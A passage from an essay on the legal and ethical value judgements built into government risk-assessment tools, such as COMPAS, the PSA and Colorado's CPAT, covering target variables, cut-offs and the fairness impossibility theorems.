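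Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, find that concession shocking. Wisconsin bars judges from using gender as a factor in sentencing. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that officials had ever discussed whether it should. The evidence suggests that the state left that decision to the vendor.

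They blame this on what they call a procurement mindset. Government purchasing rules have aims such as a good price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Federal law also exempts contracts from the public notice and comment that it requires for many new rules. An agency that buys software can therefore adopt the policy on false positives built into it without consulting the public or realizing it has done so.

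Other agencies seem to know no more than Wisconsin did. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithms and substantial detail about their development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how anyone would measure its success. Agencies may have held more than they handed over, but these governments often couldn't say what the objective was. That is a problem for Coglianese and Lehr, who expect the government to dictate the objective function in many cases.

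Mulligan and Bamberger's clearest example is a system that the US Department of Agriculture used to look for food stamp fraud. In 2002 the department barred several grocery stores that served mainly Muslim East African customers. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, payments in whole dollars, and a few households that spent unusually large sums. A newspaper reporter found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, and many families lacked transport, so they made fewer trips and bought more each time. Customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than the pound, and might spend $150 on a whole goat to freeze.

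The system relied on the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community. Officials could have used separate models for groups with different shopping habits, but that would have meant deciding which groups to recognise and whether to treat them differently. Mulligan and Bamberger regard this, with good reason, as a policy decision. Separate models for some groups might even be unlawful, so an engineer shouldn't settle the question alone.

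PredPol, a system for predicting crime, raises a similar question. It uses a model from earthquake science, in which one event makes others more likely nearby and soon afterwards. A police department that buys it also accepts its assumptions about crime, including whether burglaries and assaults spread in the same way. Dozens of American departments adopted it without any public process.

To avoid such cases, Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to adopt these systems as they would adopt a policy, with expert advice, public involvement and reasons on the record. They suggest teams of specialists that many agencies could share, and software that shows its users where the value judgements are. They invoke the same ban on arbitrary and capricious action that Coglianese and Lehr discuss, but are more pessimistic, mainly because they differ about how agencies behave. Coglianese and Lehr describe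 what a responsible agency could show a court, while the agencies Mulligan and Bamberger describe have nothing to show because they never made the decision themselves, so a judge has little basis for deferring to them.

### Who should set the values

Strandburg compares developing decision criteria, which includes building a model, with making rules. In a large system, she says, some people set the goals, others turn those goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to individual cases. With the PSA, a legislature says what bail is for, researchers and local officials produce the scores and the matrix, and a judge decides what happens to the defendant. Each group needs explanations from the others. She thinks scholars have focused too much on what to tell the person affected and neglected what these groups need to tell each other.

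Much of this, including the model's purpose and how its makers tested it, can be explained even when the model is inscrutable. But an inscrutable model makes it harder to tell whether the criteria suit an unusual case. Suppose a defendant missed two hearings last year because he was in hospital, and the court issued a warrant each time. The PSA adds 4 points to his score. Unless the judge knows that the researchers chose to count absences regardless of the reason, she may assume that the score already reflects his hospital stay and not take it into account herself. To apply the tool sensibly, she needs to know about that choice, even if making it was not her role.

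In *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017), Jessica Eaglin shows that developers of tools for predicting reoffending make judgements about punishment, and that their incentives can lead them to conflict with public law. She wants people with criminal justice expertise to help design the tools, and she wants developers to be held to account through the political process.

Ngozi Okidegbe doubts that the usual public bodies are enough. In *The Democratizing Potential of Algorithms?* (2022), she argues for giving power over pretrial algorithms to the communities that the bail system harms most. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* makes a related case for imposing direct duties of openness on the private companies that supply governments. It would base those duties on participation and community control rather than oversight by technical elites.

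These proposals can conflict. Huq recalls that Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to look found far fewer bad pipes. Residents had reasons to distrust their officials, and they were entitled to influence the decision. But anyone who wants both expert design and community control has to say which should prevail when the two conflict.

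Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that neither legislation nor judicial review has the capacity or insight to govern algorithms embedded in a bureaucracy, and that agencies need an internal law for them. He may well be right about daily management, but an internal law offers less reassurance in cases like Wisconsin's, where the agency itself doesn't seem to have asked.

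### Objections to prediction itself

Some critics think that neither better testing nor better public decisions would solve the problem, because prediction is the wrong basis for certain decisions. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people for what they might do even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's errors. One long-standing objection is that this practice fails to treat people as responsible for their own choices. Narayanan doesn't take a side on pretrial detention, but he thinks the focus on statistical fairness has drawn attention away from the larger question.

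He made a more general case with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examine systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then base decisions on the predictions. Their criticisms include that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, and that the outcome developers can measure may not be the one that matters. They find these problems in all eight systems they assess and argue that redesign can't easily remove them. They want developers to bear the burden of showing that deployment isn't harmful.

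Dasha Pruss makes a philosophical version of the objection in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (2021). She argues that tools for predicting reoffending blur the difference between finding someone liable and choosing a sentence, and that they assume legal formalism, roughly the view that judges decide by applying rules mechanically to facts. If she is right, these tools change how people think about punishment, and a judge could understand every line of the code without noticing the change.

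Removing a tool doesn't always remove the prediction, however. Where a bail statute requires judges to consider whether a defendant will return to court, a judge without a score still has to guess. Critics of detention based on risk are therefore objecting to the statute as well as the software, and mostly have to take that objection to the legislature. Their objection to the software is stronger where no prediction is needed. For example, if defendants miss court because they forget the date, a county could send reminders to everyone without scoring anyone. Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether modest improvements to a tool delay deeper reforms.

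### What a reviewing court still has to notice

Even if public bodies should make these choices, a court may have to decide whether one of them did. Suppose a state's law allows detention for those likely to flee, and a county buys a tool that predicts missed court dates of any kind. A defendant challenges its use. The judge has to ask whether the county chose to predict missed court dates or simply accepted the vendor's choice, and whether the statute permits it. She can ask both questions without deciding which outcome it would be wiser to predict. But if she assumes that "risk" means whatever the tool predicts, she won't ask either one.

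The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, has described its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that doesn't require public comment during development. A court reviewing that position would first have to decide whether the model sets the kind of policy that does require comment. To decide that, the judge would need to know what the model's designers could have done differently, though not how to build a better model.

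Critics of prediction depend on the court in a similar way. A lawyer who argues that a county should have sent reminders instead of scoring defendants has to persuade the judge that scoring them was a choice.

This reply supports a smaller role for judges than Selbst and colleagues have in mind. A judge can recognise that someone made a choice, confirm that the right body made it and leave it alone. But many disputes involve no public body. No legislature or agency decided that the tumour software should accept badly lit images, and no community board approved it. When the patient's family sues, the court has to decide who was responsible for the lighting, whether or not it is the best institution for the task.

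The writers discussed here agree on more than their titles suggest, since nearly all of them accept that someone must choose a model's goal and answer for it. They disagree on these questions:

- Can a court rely on a tool's stated target, objective function and error rates, or must it also ask what the developer left outside the system?
- Will the people who need to test a tool get the data and access to do it?
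- If a public body bought a tool without considering its design, should a court defer to the purchase, decide the matter itself or send it back?
- When experts, elected officials and affected communities disagree about a tool's goals, whose view should prevail?
- Does a person have a claim to be heard by another person even if a machine would make fewer mistakes?
- Are there decisions that nobody should base on a prediction about an individual, however accurate it is?

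## Is the choice of what to predict and optimise a value judgement?

Court databases seldom record why a defendant missed court, so developers of bail tools have to choose a recorded outcome as a proxy. In Colorado, researchers and civil liberties advocates disagreed about which outcome to use.

### Missed court dates in Colorado

The Pretrial Justice Institute, the JFA Institute and ten counties created the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT), according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019). They used 1,315 cases from a sample of 2,000 defendants. The CPAT has 12 items on matters such as housing, alcohol and past sentences, and produces a score from 0 to 82 that places the defendant in one of four risk categories. The same score covers both missing any court date and facing any new charge.

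In *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project*, Terranova and Ward (2020) tested the CPAT on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016, then built and piloted a revised version, the CPAT-R. Judges, lawyers and pretrial staff told them that courts often recorded absences that weren't the defendant's fault, for example when he was in jail elsewhere. Terranova and Ward therefore sorted absences by how the court had responded.

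| Share of released defendants who missed a date | 2015–16 sample | 2018–19 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Any missed date | 30% | 23% |
| Court did nothing ("no consequence") | 6% | 17% |
| Court tightened the bond ("low consequence") | 4% | 3% |
| Court issued a warrant or similar ("high consequence") | 20% | 7% |

After drawing these distinctions, Terranova and Ward kept any missed court date as a main outcome for the CPAT-R and made past absences an input. A defendant who missed one date in the past year gets 3 points for ever having missed one and 3 more because the absence was recent. A total of 8 is enough to move him out of the lowest risk category.

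The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado objected in an October 2020 letter that courts deciding on pretrial liberty should care about flight, wilful absence and serious crime, and that one missed court date is not evidence of any of these. It pointed out that a fifth of defendants in the first sample had a high-consequence absence, and argued that this was enough to make such absences the target. A Colorado chief judge later attached the letter to a court order, *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)* (Flynn, 2021).

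Selbst and colleagues cite the dispute as an example of a design choice that a judge might never learn about. They suggest that developers might lump all absences together because models can have trouble learning to predict rare outcomes. That reason looks weak here, because Terranova and Ward drafted the CPAT-R from the earlier sample, which had 685 defendants with high-consequence absences. The PSA also already counts only absences that led to a warrant or a similar order, so the ACLU's target was feasible.

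A warrant would still have been a proxy, because it records how the court reacted, which may not match what the defendant intended. One Colorado pretrial officer described cases where defendants arrived late and the court cancelled their warrants, but the absences stayed on the record. Asking defendants didn't settle the matter either. Of 1,731 who answered a question about absences that weren't their fault, more than half said they didn't know whether they had any.

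A different target might not have changed the ranking of defendants much. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the CPAT-R scored 0.66 at predicting any missed court date and 0.68 at predicting high-consequence ones. But the percentages that judges see would have changed. About 34 per cent of defendants in the CPAT-R's highest category missed at least one date. If only high-consequence absences counted, that figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because missed dates of any kind were about three times as common as high-consequence ones in the pilot.

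Which percentage a judge should see depends on what bail is for. The ACLU's letter cites *Reynolds v. United States* (1959), which describes bail's purpose as ensuring the defendant's "appearance and submission to the judgment of the court". A judge could read that as covering any absence, even an innocent one, that holds up a case. The ACLU reads bail law more narrowly. Researchers can't determine which reading is right by measuring how often each kind of absence occurs.

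In March 2021, Flynn withdrew his district's bond guidelines, which relied partly on CPAT scores. His order quoted the letter's claims of discrimination but didn't mention the target variable, and it let staff keep sending judges pretrial reports. The dispute didn't end the CPAT-R either. Training slides from Adams County (2024) cover its introduction there and state that validated tools "accurately assign pretrial risk", but validation doesn't settle what "risk" means.

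### Arrest as a measure of crime

Developers usually measure danger to the public by new arrests or charges. In the 2015–16 Colorado sample, 29 per cent of defendants had a new arrest while on release, but fewer than 2 per cent had one for a violent offence. In state data cited by the ACLU, more than half the arrestable offences charged against people on bond were traffic misdemeanours, drug possession or misdemeanour assault. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), an open statement by researchers, warns that tools treating any arrest as a sign of danger will label many people a threat to public safety.

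Developers have a practical reason for using a measure as broad as "any new arrest". Violent arrests were so rare that the CPAT predicted them no better than chance. But a lack of data on violence doesn't make arrests for traffic offences a good substitute for violent ones. A county could also decide not to score defendants for dangerousness at all.

Arrests also depend on what the police do. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) argues that researchers treat arrest records as facts about individuals when the records also describe how police deal with different groups. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 out of 100 people commit the same drug offence. Police arrest half the offenders in the first, which they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are 10 per cent and 5 per cent, so an accurate model will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as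 risky. A validation study will confirm the result because it will use the same kind of arrest records.

The CPAT and CPAT-R combine absences and arrests in one score, which is another design choice. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that people's values differ too much for any single number to capture them fairly. Their memo is short and very general, but a narrower version of the argument applies in Colorado. If either event counts as a failure, the model gives a missed hearing the same weight as a new felony charge. Developers could weight them differently, but they would have to decide how many missed hearings are as bad as one new felony charge.

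### Predicting cost instead of illness

Researchers can rarely check arrests against an independent record of who committed crimes, but they could make a similar check in health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs, which insurance records capture well. The software's inputs did not include race.

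The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The software's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers such as poor transport, distrust and discrimination. Because the software predicted cost rather than illness, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

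To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3 per cent for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
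| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict and reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors reviewed many patients before enrolling them in the real programme, but their discretion made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random choice among patients with similar scores.

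The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. Predicting cost had made some sense, since one aim of the programme was to save money. A hospital that cared only about savings might have preferred the original target. Other hospitals could have learned from the study that they were buying something different from what they wanted.

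### What a forecast leaves out

A good forecast may not help a judge choose what to do. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a defendant whom a model rates as high risk mainly because he is unemployed, although his record is otherwise clean. Finding him a job might not bring him to court, because unemployment may just be common among people who miss court for other reasons.

The value of an intervention depends on how much it lowers the risk. One defendant might have a 60 per cent chance of missing court because he plans to leave the state, and a text reminder might lower it to 58 per cent. Another might have a 30 per cent chance because he forgets appointments, and the reminder might lower it to 10 per cent. The reminder lowers the second man's risk by ten times as much, even though his score is lower, but a county that sent reminders only to high-risk defendants would not send him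 one. This matters in practice because better summons forms and text reminders have cut missed court dates by 13 to 21 per cent.

The open statement by researchers also argues that a combined score like Colorado's can't show which kind of help or restriction a defendant needs. Reminders, transport and flexible scheduling help people get to court, while curfews and stay-away orders are meant to protect the public. But all seven counties in Terranova and Ward's study had a chart that used the CPAT category to help set supervision, a purpose its developers hadn't built it for. One supervisor said of random drug testing, "we are just ordering it for everyone, because we don't know".

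Developers can instead try to estimate the effects of interventions, as Amanda Coston and colleagues have done for home visits in child welfare cases. But a forecast can also help officials ration scarce support if the people at greatest risk benefit most from it, so Selbst and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a government that wants to improve outcomes should reject a pure forecasting tool. Someone still has to check that the people at greatest risk do benefit most, which the health systems in Obermeyer's study had also assumed.

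### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a judge accepts the target, and a reliable model gives a defendant a 30 per cent chance of failing on release. She still has to weigh the cost of detaining him needlessly, C_fp, against the cost of releasing him if he then fails, C_fn. As with flagging someone with the PSA, detention has the lower expected cost when his probability of failing, p, is above C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn). The table applies this rule to his 30 per cent risk, setting the cost of the less serious mistake at 1 unit.

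| How the judge weighs the mistakes | Cut-off | Expected cost of detaining | Expected cost of releasing | Lower-cost choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Release |
| Failed release four times as bad | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Detain |
| Needless detention four times as bad | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 | Release |

The forecast is the same in every row. The choice of target also affects the result. Suppose the 30 per cent forecast is his chance of missing any court date. If the proportions from the Colorado pilot apply to him, his chance of a high-consequence absence is about 10 per cent, and the rule favours release in all three rows. If the proportions from the earlier sample apply instead, that chance is about 20 per cent, at the cut-off in the second row.

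The rule can also be applied in reverse, to show what value judgement a policy implies. Suppose a county detained everyone in the CPAT-R's highest category, where 34 per cent miss a date, solely to prevent absences. To justify detaining a typical person in that category, officials would have to regard one missed date as about twice as bad as one needless detention. Counties don't usually follow such a simple policy, and high scores often lead to bail money or electronic monitoring instead. Still, a judge could ask whether officials would defend that ratio in public.

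Selbst and colleagues point out that the legal system has long claimed this choice for itself. They cite William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cut-off for the probability of guilt is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Blackstone was writing about guilt, so his ratio doesn't bind a judge setting bail. But if a developer picks the bail cut-off because it gives tidy categories, nobody may have considered how to weigh one kind of error against the other.

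This version of the rule counts only mistakes, so it treats jailing a defendant who would have failed as harmless. Suppose instead that jail does harm J whether or not he would have failed, and a failure does harm F. Detention then has the lower expected harm only when p is above J/F. If a week in jail does more harm than a missed hearing, J/F is above 1, so no forecast could justify the detention.

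Developers can also build these weights into the objective function, where they are harder to see. If developers count each past failure four times instead of once, a model that fits the data well will turn a true risk of p into a score of 4p / (4p + 1 − p). The defendant with a 30 per cent risk now gets a score of 63 per cent. A county that flags scores above 50 per cent is therefore flagging defendants whose true risk is above 20 per cent, even though its cut-off seems to treat the two mistakes as equally bad. A judge who asked only about the cut-off wouldn't find this out.

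### Youth as a reason for risk and for leniency

The choice of inputs raises a different problem when the law lets the same fact count both for and against a defendant. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) examines age at sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score. But the US Supreme Court has held that juveniles are less to blame for their crimes, and it has barred the death penalty and mandatory life without parole for them. Many states also allow lighter sentences for young adults.

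Stevenson and Slobogin found that differences in age alone could explain almost 60 per cent of the variation between people's COMPAS scores for violent reoffending, more than criminal history, gender or race. San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders* quotes their finding that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds on average.

Other tools also give age a lot of weight. The CPAT adds 15 points if a defendant was first arrested at 19 or younger, but only 10 for a past prison sentence. On the PSA, being 22 or younger adds as much to the new-arrest score as three violent convictions.

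A judge who sees "high risk" next to a 19-year-old's name may assume that he has a bad record. If she lengthens his sentence for that reason, she is in effect blaming him for being young. Stevenson and Slobogin compare this mistake with the one in *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977). The trial court accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness made him less blameworthy, but sentenced him to death partly because the crime was especially cruel. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the illness had caused the cruelty.

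This does not show that developers should remove age. A judge may be entitled to treat youth as a risk if her state sentences people partly to keep dangerous offenders off the streets, but perhaps not if it sentences mainly according to blame. Judges also differ in how they treat age. In a review of about 60 studies, 57 per cent of the studies found that older offenders received shorter sentences and 40 per cent found that they received longer ones. Stevenson and Slobogin want tools to show which factors influence a score most, so that judges and legislators can decide how much youth should count.

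The argument is strongest at sentencing, where blame matters. A bail judge isn't supposed to punish anyone, so she has less reason to treat youth as mitigating. But she could still mistake a score based largely on age for evidence of a long record.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science debated a similar question long before these tools existed. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

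Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. The PSA roughly follows this division of labour: researchers produce the score, and local officials match it to release conditions. If Jeffrey is right, developers can leave judges and legislatures to weigh the consequences of mistakes.

Rudner had partly anticipated this reply, noting that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that it is correct. Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by looking at earlier stages of research. In studies of the chemical dioxin, for example, experts had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. They risked overestimating the danger if they counted these slides as tumours and underestimating it if they didn't. Their decision affected the probability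 they later reported. Justin Biddle has since applied similar arguments to tools that predict reoffending, including COMPAS.

When staff don't know whether a defendant has a drinking problem, the CPAT adds 4 points, as if he had one, but it adds nothing when they don't know whether he has served a jail sentence. The first rule can overstate the risk posed by a sober defendant, and the second can understate the risk posed by someone who has been to jail. The developers may have had a statistical reason, for instance if defendants with missing answers about alcohol failed more often. But if the data didn't settle the matter, they had to choose which mistake to risk, and a judge who sees only "Category 3" can't undo that choice.

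### What the facts can settle

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that many design questions have factual answers. Once someone has decided what to predict and how serious each kind of mistake is, a model's accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, the CPAT scored 0.58 at predicting a missed court date or new arrest in the 2015–16 sample.

Available data also rule out some options. In one of the seven Colorado counties, Terranova and Ward lacked the identifiers to match defendants to court records, so they used criminal history records to define new arrests for the whole first phase. That choice did not require a view on justice, but it could still have affected the results.

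Sometimes, however, competing versions of a tool are about equally accurate. Terranova and Ward recalculated the CPAT's points from newer data. A past prison sentence fell from 10 points to 1, and a pending case from 13 points to 2. The old and new versions both scored 0.59 for accuracy, but a defendant with only those two risk factors would score 23 out of 82 on the old version and 3 out of 62 on the new one. Similarly, a fairly small difference in performance between the health models came with a large difference in who got help. A developer might choose between such versions out of habit, without a conscious value judgement, but the choice would still affect people in ways that may matter legally.

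The choices discussed here differ in how far evidence can settle them:

| Design choice | Kind | What evidence can settle, and what it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the cut-off | Evaluative | Studies can measure the harm done by jail and by missed dates, but someone has to weigh one against the other |
| Combining several outcomes in one target | Evaluative | Data show how often each outcome occurs, but not how bad it is compared with the others |
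| Choosing the target | Mixed | Records limit the options, and tests can show how closely a proxy tracks the real concern, but law or policy has to define that concern |
| Using age as an input | Mixed | Data show how much age improves predictions, but not whether the law allows it to count |
| Scoring unknown answers | Mixed | Data may show what missing answers usually mean, and if they don't, someone has to choose which mistake to risk |
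| Choosing between equally accurate models | Mixed | Tests can show that the models tie, but can't break the tie |
| Fitting the weights once the target and objective function are fixed | Technical | The computer can find the weights that fit best |
| Measuring accuracy on new cases | Technical | Anyone with the data can repeat the test |

A judge can usually leave the choices in the last two rows to experts. For the others, she needs to know what the developers chose before she can tell whether the law already required a different choice.

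## Can a fairness metric be chosen without taking a side?

Checking whether a tool treats groups alike requires choosing a fairness metric, and the same tool can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. The best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in *Loomis*.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The article opened with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years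 later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

One pair of cases can't prove racial bias, especially since COMPAS gives young people higher scores. The main evidence came from comparing scores with later arrests, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and checked what happened to 7,214 people over two years. They counted most new arrests as reoffending, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. They flagged anyone who scored above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

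| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

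Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company pointed to predictive parity, which compares the figures in the last row, and these were fairly close. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60 per cent of those who were white and 61 per cent of those who were Black reoffended (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*).

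Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. Northpointe asked how many people with the same rating reoffended, which matters to a judge, who sees the rating but doesn't know what will happen. ProPublica asked how many of the people who didn't reoffend had been flagged, which matters to a defendant who would stay out of trouble if released.

Some critics also said ProPublica's cut-off was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in error rates at that cut-off too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction also changed the share of flags that were correct, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so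 ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Northpointe's risk scores did worse on its preferred kind of fairness test when the comparison was by sex rather than by race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A judge who took "high risk" to mean the same for both would have overestimated the risk posed by women. Northpointe offered a separate risk assessment for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

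### How the error rates are connected

The gap in error rates at Northpointe's cut-offs was no coincidence. Chouldechova shows that four quantities in the confusion table determine one another:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate.

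Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60 per cent of its flags are correct, and it flags 60 per cent of the people who have the outcome. In group A, 500 people have the outcome. The tool flags 300 of them, but also flags 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, or 40 per cent. In group B, 200 people have the outcome. The tool flags 120 of them, but also flags 80 of the 800 people without the outcome, or 10 per cent. The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, yet a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

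A county could crudely equalise the false positive rates by ignoring a random three quarters of the flags in group A, or by flagging a random third of the people in group B not already flagged.

| | Group A | Group B | Group A with fewer flags | Group B with more flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 125 | 467 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 | 50 | 320 |
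| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% | 60% | 31% |
| Share of people with the outcome caught | 60% | 60% | 15% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Dropping flags in group A spares 150 people a wrongful flag, but the county misses another 225 people who will have the outcome. Adding flags in group B catches about 27 more people but wrongly flags 240 more. Random selection ignores information, so a county would usually do better by setting a different cut-off for each group. It still couldn't make all three rates match, because the base rates would still differ.

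### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova concludes from the equation that if two groups have different base rates and a tool satisfies predictive parity, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. One of those rates can be equal, as the false negative rate was in the example. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, as with a perfect predictor, because PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

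Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group who get a score of, say, 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
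- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

When base rates differ, a score can satisfy calibration and both balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The balance conditions require x to be the same in both groups, and likewise y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, then y must equal both 0.5(1 − x + y) and 0.2(1 − x + y). That is possible only if 1 − x + y is zero, which makes y equal to 0 and x equal to 1. Everyone with the outcome must therefore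 score 1 and everyone else 0.

When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, but a useful tool won't necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a tool that meets them by assigning everyone the same score. They also prove that a method can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimates, so a court can't avoid the conflict by getting rid of the software.

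The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, try to avoid the theorem's conflict by proposing a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even in non-trivial cases. A developer who adopted it would still have to explain why the weaker condition was enough. Ben Green and Lily Hu object to calling the result an impossibility of fairness. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say this mistakes "the map for the territory", because the theorem is about statistics and fairness is a moral idea.

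Their objection is sound, but a county still has to choose a cut-off. If base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, some of these rates will differ between groups, and the choice of metric affects who bears the mistakes.

### What equal error rates cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure what a county would give up by imposing a fairness metric on bail decisions. They used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County and trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that would each detain 30 per cent of defendants.

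"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" proves that the rule that prevents as much violent crime as possible applies the same risk cut-off to everyone. In Broward County, that rule would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. To equalise these false positive rates with the least loss of safety, a county would need a higher cut-off for Black defendants. The proof does not settle whether the law allows that.

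| Requirement added | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

If released defendants would otherwise have committed 100 violent crimes, equalising the false positive rates would raise the number to about 107. The researchers can estimate that increase, but not whether equal rates justify it. A single cut-off also reflects the view that equality means the county should hold everyone to the same standard of risk. Someone who thinks innocent people should face the same chance of jail whatever their race will reject that view.

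The estimate also assumes that the number of detainees is fixed and that jail and release are the only options. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that a county might instead offer support to released defendants or replace detention with supervision, but their figures don't cover those options.

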